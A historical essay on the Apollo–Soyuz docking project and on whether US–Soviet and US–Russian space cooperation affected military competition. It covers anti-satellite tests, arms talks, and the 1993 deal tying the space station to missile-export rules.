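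Each country then built its own half of the docking system, according to *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System* by Swan, who worked for Rockwell, the American contractor. The teams therefore had to prove repeatedly that the halves fitted together, first with two-fifths-scale models and then in fourteen weeks of trials in 1973. *The Partnership* reports that three more rounds of tests followed. The first, in Houston in the summer of 1974, checked that the docking systems held up under the heaviest loads.

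Apollo took the active role in the first docking, on 17 July 1975, and Soyuz took it when the craft separated and docked again two days later. During the second docking, Apollo's side thrusters fired by mistake and jolted both craft, but the connection held. Alexei Eliseev, the Soviet flight director, recalled in his memoirs that the Americans denied firing the thrusters until the telemetry proved it. Syromyatnikov later conceded that the Soviet side was partly to blame. Both governments had an interest in playing the incident down, and it soon dropped out of public view.

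### The docking module

The crews could not simply open the hatches between the two cabins. Apollo's cabin held pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of sea-level pressure. Soyuz held a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen at about 760 millimetres, much like ordinary air. Anyone who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo risked decompression sickness, in which nitrogen forms bubbles in the blood and tissues. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand flushes out the nitrogen, but NASA's doctors wanted three to four hours of it.

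NASA therefore built a docking module, a small airlock that Apollo carried into orbit. One end fitted Apollo's existing docking gear and the other had the new ring. According to *The Partnership*, the September 1971 design was 1.42 metres across inside, with room for two people in spacesuits. It had its own air supply and a radio that worked on the Soviet frequency, so NASA could avoid most changes to Apollo. The module was also a refuge. Clarke Covington, one of its designers, liked knowing that an astronaut in trouble aboard the Soviet craft was minutes away from American equipment that had passed NASA's safety tests.

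In October 1972 the Soviets also offered to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the two craft were docked, which removed the need for long spells of breathing oxygen, according to *The Partnership*. The crew of Soyuz 16 rehearsed this in December 1974, lowering the cabin pressure to 540 and then 510 millimetres of mercury.

### Two control centres and one set of documents

By April 1972 George Low of NASA was confident that a joint flight was technically possible but doubted that the two organisations could manage it. The Soviets had been slow to respond even to a proposal for regular telephone calls between the project's directors. Low told them in Moscow that unless the two sides could agree on firm principles for organisation, documents and schedules, he would advise Nixon against the flight.

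*Background on Rendezvous and Docking Agreements* reproduces the text they signed on 6 April. Each country would control its own spacecraft from its own centre and consult the other about joint operations. If equipment failed, the host country would decide what to do aboard its own craft, following plans both sides had approved in advance. The host commander would decide when there was no time to ask the ground. Each centre would receive the other's television pictures immediately, but could listen to the other's conversations with its crew only by arrangement. Crews would learn enough of the other's language to understand and respond to instructions.

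These terms specified who would decide in almost any situation without putting either crew under foreign command. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, later told senators that in an emergency the two spacecraft would undock and each country would deal with its own.

Two technical directors, Glynn Lunney for NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev for the Soviets, ran the project. Under them, five working groups of American and Soviet specialists dealt with flight plans, guidance, docking hardware, communications and life support. People who would help run the flight joined the groups two years before it. After the Moscow talks of 1971, Johnson concluded that letters and occasional meetings would never produce a finished design. He wanted the main designers to meet often and have the authority to make technical decisions on the spot.

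The work was slow. After the July 1972 meeting in Houston, Pete Frank, who chaired NASA's flight-planning group, wrote in notes reproduced in *The Partnership*, "Translations cannot be trusted." Diagrams and pictures helped. *The Partnership* recounts that in the April talks, some passages agreed in English sounded like a different agreement once an interpreter had put them into Russian and back. The negotiators responded by writing everything down in both languages and signing both versions. A signed, dimensioned drawing let a factory in one country make a part that fitted one made in the other, and neither side had to show the other how its own part worked.

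### What the Soviets disclosed

NASA had much less to reveal than the Soviets because it had already published a great deal about Apollo. The Soviets had to explain failures they would normally have kept quiet about. The worst was Soyuz 11 in June 1971, when a valve opened as the craft prepared to re-enter the atmosphere, the cabin lost its air, and all three cosmonauts died. NASA needed an explanation because its astronauts would be entering the same type of spacecraft, and Lunney was still pressing Bushuyev about the accident in 1973.

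In August 1974 Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the station Salyut 3. Bushuyev discussed the flight with Lunney by telephone the day after launch, and the cosmonauts briefed the American crew. According to *The Partnership*, the Soviets explained that Soyuz 15 had been testing an automatic docking system that the joint mission would not use. This answered NASA's question about safety without mentioning that Salyut 3 was a military reconnaissance station under a civilian name.

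The fullest account came after 5 April 1975, when a Soyuz launcher failed on its way to orbit and the crew came down in deep snow 1,800 kilometres from the pad. Bushuyev told the Americans that a relay had failed and fired some of the explosive latches between two rocket stages too early, so the stages did not separate properly. He said the rockets assigned to the joint mission had a newer relay and different circuits. According to *The Partnership*, rockets with these changes had flown ten times. NASA was satisfied and sent a summary to Congress. The launcher was descended from an intercontinental missile, but the information concerned a faulty part and revealed nothing about the missiles the Soviet Union then had in service.

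The Soviets also gave Americans access to Soviet sites. In October 1970, NASA engineers became the first official NASA delegation to visit the cosmonaut training centre at Star City, outside Moscow, according to NASA's *50 Years Ago*. American astronauts later trained there. *The Partnership* reports that in October 1973 the Soviets agreed to let American specialists go to the Baikonur launch site to check American radio equipment in the Soyuz that would make the flight. In December 1974, several hundred journalists, most of whom had never been allowed into Star City, attended a press conference there.

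Each of these disclosures concerned something that could injure the other side's crew or stop the flight. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* (1975) lists testing compatible rendezvous and docking systems as the mission's main goal, and the Soviets disclosed about as much as that goal required.

### What stayed closed

The Soviets built a new test site for the project, outside the secret installations where they normally tested spacecraft. They did not publish their spending on the mission. Lunney asked for data from the Salyut stations in 1974 and for future Soviet plans in 1975, which suggests that the earlier disclosures had not extended to the rest of the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that when American scientists later placed experiments on Soviet biological satellites, the Soviets kept the scientists away from the launch and recovery sites.

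The two sides also had different rules about publicity. Before Soyuz 16, the Soviets offered NASA five days' notice of the launch, then added that NASA must keep it from the press until the flight began. NASA declined the advance notice. On the morning of the launch, the first Soviet call reached a security guard in Houston because Lunney had not yet come to work.

NASA's independent safety panel, set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, had no first-hand data on Soyuz. One member watched tests in Moscow, but the panel relied mostly on the American working-group chairmen, who vouched for Soviet management. In February 1975 it concluded that it was essentially as confident in crew safety as it had been for earlier crewed flights in Earth orbit. That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the chairmen had spent years on the project and were not independent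 of it.

The panel also met Bushuyev in Houston. *The Partnership* recounts that an interpreter first had to explain that the panel's members had nothing to do with American intelligence, because Russian uses one word, *bezopasnost'*, for both safety and security. Lunney asked the questions for the panel so that the meeting would not seem like an interrogation. He also reminded the members how Apollo might look to a Soviet safety board, since its cabin was filled with pure oxygen and a short circuit could start a fire.

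### Proxmire, the CIA and technology transfer

Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the subcommittee overseeing NASA's funding, argued that the flight endangered American astronauts and that the Soviets would gain more from it than the United States. On 4 June 1975 Duckett briefed the subcommittee in a closed session, summarised in the CIA memorandum *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975). He expected very few technical benefits for the United States and said the mission's value to Americans had to be judged politically. He thought the Soviet gains would be "fairly minimal" because so much about Apollo was already public, and that the main one would be seeing how efficiently Americans trained their crews. When Senator Walter Huddleston asked whether the United States might lose classified technology, Duckett replied that NASA was taking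 all necessary precautions.

Another CIA official had given a similar answer two years earlier. When congressional staff asked what the United States could gain technologically, the official said it could gain little or nothing, according to the CIA's *Briefing to the House of Representatives Science and Astronautics Committee* (1973).

Proxmire first pressed the safety objection in public by releasing part of Duckett's testimony on 2 July, including the opinion that the Soviets were not "in good shape to handle two missions at once". Two cosmonauts were already aboard the station Salyut 4, and Proxmire wanted NASA to wait until they came home. NASA replied that the Soviets would use separate control centres and teams. It calculated that the two missions would be in contact with the same Soviet ground station only twice, for about half a minute and a minute and a half. As Time's *Appointment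 in Space* reported, NASA said it had full confidence in the Soviet controllers, and it kept to the schedule.

On 14 July, the day before launch, Proxmire published a list of criticisms, reprinted in *The Partnership*, that he attributed to CIA data. He said that the Soyuz docking system had failed almost half the time. That failure rate was less of a concern for the joint flight than it seemed, because Apollo did most of the manoeuvring and the mission did not use the automatic system that had failed on Soyuz 15. He also said that there had been "some technology flow" to the Soviet Union, mainly from watching American management and operations, and that future joint missions would carry a greater risk.

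The CIA had little reason to flatter the project, so its low estimate of Soviet gains is fairly credible. But Duckett was speaking before the flight, from secret sources, and neither his briefing nor Proxmire's list measured what Soviet industry did with what it had learned. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that the two sides still disagreed, with critics saying a transfer of American space technology had been inevitable and supporters denying any significant transfer. Scientists at its workshop on space cooperation thought that exchanging hardware always complicated matters and that full joint missions were the hardest form of cooperation to manage.

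The evidence suggests that the Soviets gained some know-how about running large projects but little equipment. The Americans also benefited. The mission's most lasting technology was the docking system that grew out of Syromyatnikov's design, and the International Space Station still uses a derivative of it. Talks between rival engineers about other equipment could raise separate worries. The National Security Archive describes a CIA report on Soviet interest in NASA's spacesuits, which followed meetings of the joint group on space biology and medicine.

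### Agree on the interface and keep the insides national

Apollo–Soyuz supports a design rule for joint projects between rivals, including any that might involve AI. The two countries should agree in detail on the points where their systems meet, and each should build and run the rest of its own system. This worked for a docking because the two sides could test the connection together on the ground and a fault in it would be obvious to both.

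The rule of sharing only interface details had exceptions. If a failure inside one craft could kill the other's crew, the engineers had to examine the systems involved, which is why NASA learned about Soviet valves and relays. Years of close work also taught each side how the other organised itself, and restricting technical details could not prevent that.

The separation also protected the work from politics. In October 1973, while the two governments were airlifting weapons to opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, American engineers in Moscow learned of the fighting only when an interpreter read about it in a newspaper on a bus. Low noted that nobody mentioned the war or the Soviet campaign against the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov during the visit. But the same separation left the engineers in no position to moderate the war.

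Neither side could learn about the other's weapons through the rule, because the engineers had designed the project so that neither had to show any. The docking ring could grip only a craft with a matching ring, so it was of little use for seizing an enemy satellite, but the Americans could not learn from inspecting it whether the Soviets had other means of attacking one. Arms control, by contrast, requires a state to let its rival check what it most wants to hide.

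At the June 1975 briefing, the senators asked the CIA what share of Soyuz flights were for intelligence or military purposes, how many military personnel worked in the Soviet space programme, and whether Soviet work on an anti-satellite weapon violated the Outer Space Treaty. By then NASA had been working with Soviet engineers for more than four years, but Congress still had to take these questions to an intelligence agency. Duckett said that the treaty question was not really the CIA's responsibility and that the State Department might have a position on it.

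## Did the military competition slacken while they cooperated?

When the senators asked about the Soviet anti-satellite weapon in June 1975, it had not flown against a target for three and a half years. That pause covered almost all of the joint project and is the best sign that the two powers held back while they worked together. They showed no similar restraint with nuclear weapons. The American stock of strategic warheads, which could reach the rival's homeland, roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet stock grew faster from a lower base. Both countries added warheads mainly by fitting several to each missile, which SALT I allowed. The total American stockpile did shrink slowly as the armed forces retired older short-range weapons, but that decline began in the late 1960s, before the joint project.

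Military satellite launches are a poor measure of the military competition because the Soviet Union labeled most of its satellites "Cosmos" regardless of their purpose. It announced even its first interceptor test as a flight carrying scientific equipment, according to *The History of US Anti-Satellite Weapons* (Leitenberg, 1984). *Soviet Strides in Space*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, counts 101 Soviet launches in 1982, the year the space agreement lapsed, but that total includes both military and civilian flights.

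The interceptor tests are easier to count because the US military tracked the flights and their debris. The figures below come from Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) and match Leitenberg's total of 20 tests from 1968 to 1983.

| Year | Cooperation in space | Soviet interceptors sent at a target | Other military events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Docking talks begin | 2 | |
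| 1971 | NASA and the Academy sign a science agreement | 3 | |
| 1972 | Nixon and Kosygin sign the space agreement | 0 | SALT I |
| 1973 | Joint docking tests | 0 | |
| 1974 | Joint crew training | 0 | Moscow launches Salyut 3 |
| 1975 | Apollo and Soyuz dock | 0 | Salyut 3 fires its gun; Washington retires its anti-satellite missiles |
| 1976 | Talks on a successor mission | 4 | |
| 1977 | The governments renew the agreement | 4 | Ford orders a new anti-satellite weapon |
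| 1978 | Planning for the successor stalls | 1 | Anti-satellite talks begin |
| 1979 | A Soviet biology flight carries American experiments | 0 | Anti-satellite talks end; Moscow invades Afghanistan |
| 1980–81 | Existing projects continue | 3 | |
| 1982 | The agreement lapses | 1 | |
| 1983–86 | Low-level scientific work only | 0 | An American missile destroys a satellite in a 1985 test |
| 1987 | The governments sign a new agreement | 0 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
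| 1988–91 | Work under the new agreement | 0 | Moscow flight-tests the rocket for a new interceptor |

The Soviet system was called *Istrebitel Sputnikov*, or "satellite fighter". RussianSpaceWeb's *IS anti-satellite system* traces it to the aftermath of the 1960 U-2 shootdown, when the United States switched from aircraft to satellites to photograph Soviet missile sites and Moscow set out to stop the satellites. A rocket adapted from an intercontinental missile put the interceptor into orbit, where it changed its orbit several times until it passed close to the target and exploded. Its shrapnel was effective within about 50 metres.

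The weapon had serious limits. Ground crews could launch it only when the Earth's rotation had brought the launch site under the target's orbit, and even then the target was usually too far away, so they could attack any one satellite only once every few days. The weapon could reach American reconnaissance satellites, which flew low, but not the early-warning satellites some 36,000 kilometres up.

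### An armed station during joint training

Salyut 3 went into orbit in June 1974, while American astronauts and Soviet cosmonauts were training together for the joint flight. Besides reconnaissance equipment, the station carried a rapid-fire gun adapted from an aircraft cannon, meant to defend it against American spacecraft that might come to inspect or attack it. In January 1975, after the last crew had left, ground controllers fired the gun remotely and then brought the station down. Apollo and Soyuz docked six months later. Americans suspected that the station was military, but the gun became widely known only after the Cold War.

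Secure World Foundation lists crewed gun platforms among many Soviet ideas for attacking satellites, most of which never got past the design stage. Salyut 3 originated in the 1960s, so it is weak evidence about Soviet leaders' choices after détente began. It does show that they saw no conflict between testing a weapon on one spacecraft and preparing another to receive American visitors. They flew a second military station, Salyut 5, in 1976.

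Both countries eventually gave up on crewed military stations because uncrewed satellites could do the same work for less money. The United States cancelled its station in 1969, before the docking talks, and the Soviet Union stopped a few years after the joint flight.

### Why did the interceptor tests stop in 1971?

Moscow never explained the pause, because it never admitted to the tests. That leaves the dates, and several explanations fit some of them.

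The timing of Apollo–Soyuz fits the end of the pause in Soviet interceptor tests better than its beginning. The Soviet leadership decided in May 1970 to open docking talks, then carried out five interceptor tests over the next nineteen months. The last took place on 3 December 1971, in the same weeks that engineers from both countries were in Moscow settling the design of the docking ring. The tests resumed in February 1976, seven months after the joint flight. Soviet leaders may have wanted to avoid a scandal while the flight was pending. If so, they held back only until it was over, and the restraint did not carry over into anything else. This would be an attempt to look cooperative, which belongs under rivalry by other means. It would also be a weak example, since Washington hardly mentioned the tests in public anyway.

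SALT has similar problems as an explanation for the pause in Soviet tests. In the missile agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites that the other used for verification. The December 1971 test was the only one in the series at the low altitude where reconnaissance satellites flew, and repeating it just after that promise would have looked bad. But the Soviets had tested throughout the SALT negotiations, and they resumed while SALT I was still in force. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, a chapter of a 1985 study for Congress, the agreements protected only the satellites used to check them and left both countries free to develop and test weapons that could attack those satellites.

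China may explain more about the Soviet tests. Leitenberg cites studies that found the tests tended to follow Chinese satellite launches. China launched its first two satellites in April 1970 and March 1971 and no more until 1975, when it launched three. The Soviet tests resumed two months after the last of those. The targets also flew in orbits closer to those of Chinese satellites than to those of any American ones. However, the Soviets began their intercept tests in 1968, before China had a satellite, and their engineers may have chosen those orbits because they were easy to reach from the launch site.

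The most mundane explanation for the pause is that the engineers were reworking the design. American observers detected Soviet ground tests of parts of the system during this time. The interceptors that flew from 1976 were an improved model with new methods of approach, including one that stayed in a low orbit and then climbed quickly to the target's height. By some American estimates, half or fewer of the later tests succeeded, which suggests the engineers were still looking for a guidance system that worked.

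A redesign and the gap in Chinese launches together explain the timing of the tests at least as well as détente does, without assuming any restraint by Soviet leaders. None of these explanations rests on a Soviet document about why the tests stopped, so the joint flight may still have contributed a little.

In 1975, the year of the joint flight, the United States also retired the few nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles it had kept in the Pacific since 1964. Leitenberg wonders whether Washington meant this as a hint that Moscow should stop testing too. He notes that in 1979 American officials complained that the Soviets had not matched American gestures of restraint. But a nuclear warhead in space was useful only in an all-out nuclear war, and the Pentagon began developing a non-nuclear replacement in 1974–75.

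### Ford's order of January 1977

President Ford talked to the Apollo and Soyuz crews during their joint flight. Eighteen months later, on 18 January 1977, two days before he left office, he ordered the Pentagon to acquire a new anti-satellite weapon. The National Security Council's *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (1977) is a copy of the order.

Ford wanted an anti-satellite weapon because the Soviet Union had begun to use satellites to find ships and pass their positions to long-range anti-ship missiles in real time, not because of the Soviet tests. Scowcroft (1976), in *U.S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities*, told him that a panel of advisers saw an urgent need to be able to destroy such satellites. The tests did worry Ford, and in July 1976 he had told officials to make American satellites harder to attack, citing the "emerging Soviet anti-satellite capability" in the State Department's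 *National Security Decision Memorandum 333*.

Ford agreed. His order, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*, called for an interceptor that could disable six to ten important Soviet satellites within a week, and a secret way to disable satellites electronically at much higher altitudes. He also asked for ideas on arms control, such as limits on weapons that could reach high orbits, but told officials not to let that work delay the weapon.

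The order doesn't mention joint space work, and it is hard to see how joint work could have changed the decision. Satellites had become useful in battle, so both armed forces wanted to be able to attack them. Some satellites guided missiles to American ships, and a friendly docking did not reduce that danger.

### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

President Carter kept Ford's weapon programme and also proposed talks. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, raised the idea in Moscow in March 1977, but talks did not begin until June 1978, partly because American officials disagreed about what they wanted. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban tests. The Pentagon wanted to keep testing until the United States had caught up, and worried that nobody could verify whether the Soviets had destroyed their interceptors. Leitenberg points out that these aims conflicted, since leaving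 tests legal would also let the Soviets improve their weapon.

The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in early 1979 and in Vienna from April to June 1979. They came closer to an agreement than the later breakdown suggests. In about March 1979, Vance thought they might have a first agreement, or at least an agreement in principle, ready for the June summit at which Carter and Brezhnev were to sign SALT II (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*). In May the delegations began work on a joint draft.

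One obstacle to an agreement was whose satellites it would cover. Moscow did not want to protect Chinese satellites, or an American satellite that China was really using. Another was a Soviet demand for an exception that would let a country act against a satellite involved in a "hostile act". American officials thought the Soviets had in mind, among other things, satellites that might one day broadcast television directly into Soviet homes. In Vienna on 4 May, Soviet negotiators insisted on the right to take immediate action, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*. Vance told the Soviet ambassador on 17 May that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", because either side could escape it by claiming to be a victim, according to the department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. He offered instead to reaffirm the right of self-defence and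 to provide for consultation and withdrawal.

Leitenberg writes that Moscow turned down the American proposal to suspend testing for a year. But Vance's talking points of 17 May describe the Soviet response to it as welcome, so the refusal probably came later or concerned the terms.

The Space Shuttle was also a problem because NASA had designed it to approach satellites in orbit and bring them home, and Soviet negotiators wanted any agreement to limit it as a potential weapon. State Department historian Chris Tudda lists this demand among the main things that hampered the talks in his *Preface* to the department's volume of Carter's arms control papers. Yet the Soviet Academy of Sciences had agreed in 1977 to study docking the Shuttle with a Soviet space station, and two years of planning a joint flight had not persuaded Moscow that the vehicle was harmless. When the Soviet foreign minister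 proposed a treaty banning weapons in space in August 1981, Stearman (1981), in *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, told his superiors at the National Security Council that the Shuttle's first flight had probably prompted the proposal.

The talks never resumed after June 1979. Yungblud and Zboyev (2019), in *Soviet-American Talks 1978–1979 on Prohibition of Antisatellite Weapons*, write that the two sides first waited for the Senate to ratify SALT II and then broke off the talks over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They also argue that Washington asked for Soviet concessions without offering anything of equal value. The criticism is fair because the Soviets had a working interceptor and the Americans had only a programme to build one.

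Still, the talks coincided with a second Soviet pause in interceptor tests. The Soviets tested an interceptor on 19 May 1978, 20 days before the first meeting, and did not test another until 18 April 1980, after the talks had collapsed. Wilson (1979) reported in the Washington Post that the lull had raised hopes in the Carter administration of slowing the race. The pause may have had other causes, including the string of failures in 1977, but its dates closely match those of the arms talks. It began in a year when the joint space project was stalling.

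### From renewal to lapse

NASA wanted to plan a successor to Apollo–Soyuz before the flight, but the Soviets preferred to finish the first project. In October 1976 the two sides agreed in Washington to study a joint flight of the Shuttle and a Salyut station. The Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies but had to come home after a short stay, while a Salyut could remain in orbit for years. NASA and the Academy signed an agreement on 11 May 1977 that assumed a first flight in 1981. They also agreed to consider an international space platform.

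Vance and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko renewed the 1972 agreement for five years on 18 May 1977, effective 24 May. On 23 May the Soviet Union launched an interceptor at a target satellite, and in June it launched another at the same target. Both missed. The renewal evidently did not lead Soviet commanders to delay the launches.

In November 1977 the Soviets brought 11 proposals for experiments to a planning meeting in Moscow. The two sides scheduled three more meetings for 1978, but the American government asked to postpone them while it reviewed the project. In *Soviet Attitude Toward International Cooperation in Space*, a study for Congress, Whelan blames politics for the halt. Relations had soured over human rights, and they worsened when Washington recognised China in January 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended the project, which had already been idle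 for more than a year.

Politics may not have been the only reason. NASA's head of space science, Noel Hinners, told Congress in February 1978 that he would support the flight only if its experiments could compete with others NASA was considering. By then the White House was asking whether the United States should be seen joining the Soviets in another expensive show. Apollo–Soyuz had needed no such justification because both governments wanted the symbol. By 1978 the United States no longer did, and the practical case was not strong enough to justify the project on its own.

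The United States let the agreement lapse in May 1982, and the joint working groups dissolved. In 1984 the two countries closed the direct line that had carried weather data between Washington and Moscow since the 1960s.

### The work that survived

Some smaller projects continued. The Soviet Union flew American biology experiments on uncrewed satellites in 1975, 1977 and 1979. In December 1983 it launched another such satellite, carrying monkeys and four American medical devices, three weeks after Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. NASA and the Academy had planned the flight before the agreement lapsed and finished it under their own arrangements. NASA also kept receiving bone scans of Salyut crews.

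The most useful joint project to survive was Cospas-Sarsat, a rescue system that the two countries ran with Canada and France. Satellites picked up signals from emergency beacons on aircraft and ships. Ground stations worked out each beacon's position from the way the satellite's motion shifted the signal's frequency, and passed that position to rescuers. The Soviets put receivers on their own satellites, and the Americans carried Canadian and French equipment on theirs. As with the docking ring, the partners had to agree on the signal and could keep the rest to themselves.

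In February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, assured senators that the search and rescue work would go on. The first Soviet satellite in the system went up at the end of June 1982, about five weeks after the space agreement lapsed. In September it helped Canadian rescuers find the survivors of a light-aircraft crash. In October 1984 the four countries agreed to move from trials to regular operations.

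Politicians had little reason to cancel the system. It saved lives, cost little, and did not require American and Soviet leaders to appear together on television. It also had four members, so Washington could treat it as work with Canada and France. Working through other countries also allowed American instruments to reach Halley's comet on Soviet spacecraft. Three American experiments flew on the two probes that Moscow launched in 1984, but they went through West German and Hungarian partners, and the Soviet Union did not officially recognise American participation, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*.

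These projects lasted because they had so little to do with the rivalry, which is also why they could do little to moderate it. The Soviet Union carried out its last interceptor test on 18 June 1982, less than two weeks before it launched its first rescue satellite.

### The agreement of April 1987

The United States was the first to show renewed interest in cooperation. President Reagan called for it in June 1984, and Congress passed a law that year urging him to pursue it. The law proposed a simulated rescue in which an astronaut with a jetpack would fly from the Shuttle to a Salyut station. Moscow did not take up the offer. Soviet officials argued that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for missile defences, some of them based in space, was a serious obstacle, and that the two governments had to settle larger military questions before discussing big projects. Khrushchev had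 set a similar condition in 1961.

Progress on arms control again came before cooperation in space. The two governments had reopened arms negotiations in March 1985, and in February 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped insisting on limits to Reagan's missile defences as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. On 15 April, Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed a new space agreement in Moscow, during a visit that was mainly about missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty on 8 December.

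Accompaniment fits this episode better than spillover does. The space agreement was signed eight months before the missile treaty, which is the order that spillover requires, but negotiators had been working on the missiles since 1981, and the decisive Soviet concession came before the space agreement. The space agreement was also modest, covering scientific work with uncrewed spacecraft and exchanges of data but no joint crewed flight. It is difficult to see what Moscow would have given up in a missile treaty to obtain it.

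Anti-satellite weapons followed a separate course. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put such weapons into space, but left unclear whether he meant to stop testing them. In September 1985 an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American satellite. Congress then barred further tests against satellites for as long as the Soviets refrained, and the Pentagon gave up its anti-satellite programme in 1988. By then both countries had stopped testing their weapons, although no treaty required it and, for most of that time, they had no space agreement.

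### The best case for an effect

Supporters of joint work can still argue that it had benefits that a count of weapons would not show. It may have built ties between scientists, improved each public's view of the rival, or left habits that officials could use later.

Scientists have the strongest claim to have restrained the military competition. After the space cooperation agreement lapsed in 1982, Soviet researchers continued to present radar data from their Venus probes at American conferences, and in 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov spoke with Congressman George Brown over a satellite television link. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, later advised Gorbachev on missile defence and argued against an expensive race to match Reagan's programme. In 1986 Velikhov also helped American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear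 test site.

These contacts probably did influence Soviet policy, but the joint flight doesn't deserve credit for them. Velikhov was a nuclear physicist, and he and Sagdeev got to know many of their American counterparts through discussions of arms control. Their advice also mattered because Gorbachev wanted it. In 1984, the year before he took power, Soviet officials warned that even exchanges between individual scientists could not last without an agreement between the governments.

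Millions of people watched the handshake in orbit live. Whelan, writing for Congress in 1982, judged that the flight's success "gave detente another push forward", and a NASA official claimed that it had improved relations "in our small way", but neither gave a measure of the effect. American critics called the flight a "costly space circus". Whelan also describes how easily opponents of SALT II revived distrust of Moscow in 1979, when officials published evidence of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Whatever goodwill the flight had created did not protect the treaty, which Carter had signed a few months earlier.

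The best-supported part of the case is that cooperation built habits. NASA and the Academy reused their working groups, their way of writing agreements and some of their people when they planned the Shuttle–Salyut flight, and the docking design was used again when American shuttles visited Mir in the 1990s. But these were habits of running spaceflights, and the people who had them did not negotiate about weapons. Paul Warnke, the director of the arms control agency, and then the diplomat Robert Buchheim led the American delegation to the anti-satellite talks. The Soviet delegation never acknowledged having an interceptor, and in 1979 the two sides were still arguing over whether the Shuttle was a weapon.

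## Did the later partnership with Russia, or the exclusion of China, change military behaviour?

On 2 September 1993, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a memorandum in Washington in which Russia promised to follow Western rules on exporting missile technology. At the same ceremony they announced that their countries would build a space station together. American officials had linked the two subjects in talks with Moscow over the summer, and notes of those talks survive. No such record connects Apollo–Soyuz to a weapons agreement, so 1993 is the strongest case for the claim that cooperation in space changed what a former enemy did with military technology.

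### The engines for India

The dispute began with a contract worth about $350 million, signed shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. Glavkosmos, the trading company of the Soviet and then the Russian space industry, promised the Indian Space Research Organisation two cryogenic rocket engines and the know-how to build more. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be stored at extremely low temperatures. They get more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines do, so they suit the upper stages of rockets that lift heavy satellites.

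The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement that seven industrial countries made in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. Members apply shared guidelines, which also cover space launchers, through their own export laws. The regime is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Neither Russia nor India was a member. In 1992 the United States imposed trade sanctions on both Glavkosmos and the Indian agency.

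Russian and Indian officials answered that the engines had only peaceful uses. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article, still makes the Indian case that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine. That is true of engines that burn liquid hydrogen, but the first intercontinental missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is also cryogenic. Both superpowers soon replaced those missiles because crews had to fuel them just before launch.

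According to the White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Federation* (1993), President Clinton told Yeltsin on 28 June 1993 that his experts believed the sales could lead to an Indian system for delivering nuclear weapons. Commercial competition also mattered. Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, later told the Russian parliament that cancelling the contract would remove a possible competitor to both Russia and the United States in launching satellites.

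### What each side traded

Russian space officials were the first to suggest a joint station. In March 1993 Koptev and the head of Energia, the company that built Soyuz and Mir, wrote to NASA that combining the two countries' efforts could save "billions of dollars", as Logsdon and Millar recount. NASA needed the help because several of Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel its own planned station, Freedom, which survived a House vote in June by 216 to 215. The White House also wanted a dramatic way to support Yeltsin, who was fighting his parliament for political survival.

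In Vancouver on 4 April 1993, Yeltsin told Clinton that Russia could not go back completely on a deal signed by the Soviet Union. He suggested delivering the engines without the technology and asked for an agreement on space launches in return, according to the White House's *Meeting with Russian President Boris Yeltsin on Security Issues* (1993). Russia wanted to earn hard currency by launching other countries' commercial satellites, and the United States could keep it out of that market because nearly all such satellites contained American parts that needed an export licence. The American notes of the two presidents' conversations became widely available with the National Security Archive's *The First Six Months of Clinton-Russian Relations* (2023).

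The talks then stalled. In June the two governments postponed Chernomyrdin's visit to Washington, and the Clinton administration prepared further sanctions but waived them while negotiations went on, as an American official explained in a briefing reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. In the call of 28 June, Clinton said US law left him little room and that he needed an agreement by 15 July. Yeltsin replied that rocket engines were a matter for experts, but said Russia was ready to join the Freedom project.

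Clinton and Yeltsin met in Tokyo on 10 July. Clinton acknowledged that the Indian contract was difficult for Yeltsin, then said that Russia had a lot to gain in "Space Launch and Space projects". Yeltsin immediately mentioned the space station Freedom. He said he had fired his negotiators and put Koptev in charge, and he proposed that Russia send India no technology until January if Washington imposed no sanctions in the meantime. Clinton asked him to send the new team to Washington within days, according to the White House's *Memcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1993).

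That week, Russia agreed to follow the missile-export guidelines from 1 November and to freeze the transfer to India. The two governments also agreed to work together on launches and a space station (Scherr, *U.S., Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines*, US Information Agency, 1993). In September, an American official briefing reporters put the missile memorandum "at the head of the list" of what Gore and Chernomyrdin had signed, ahead of the station (White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official*, 1993).

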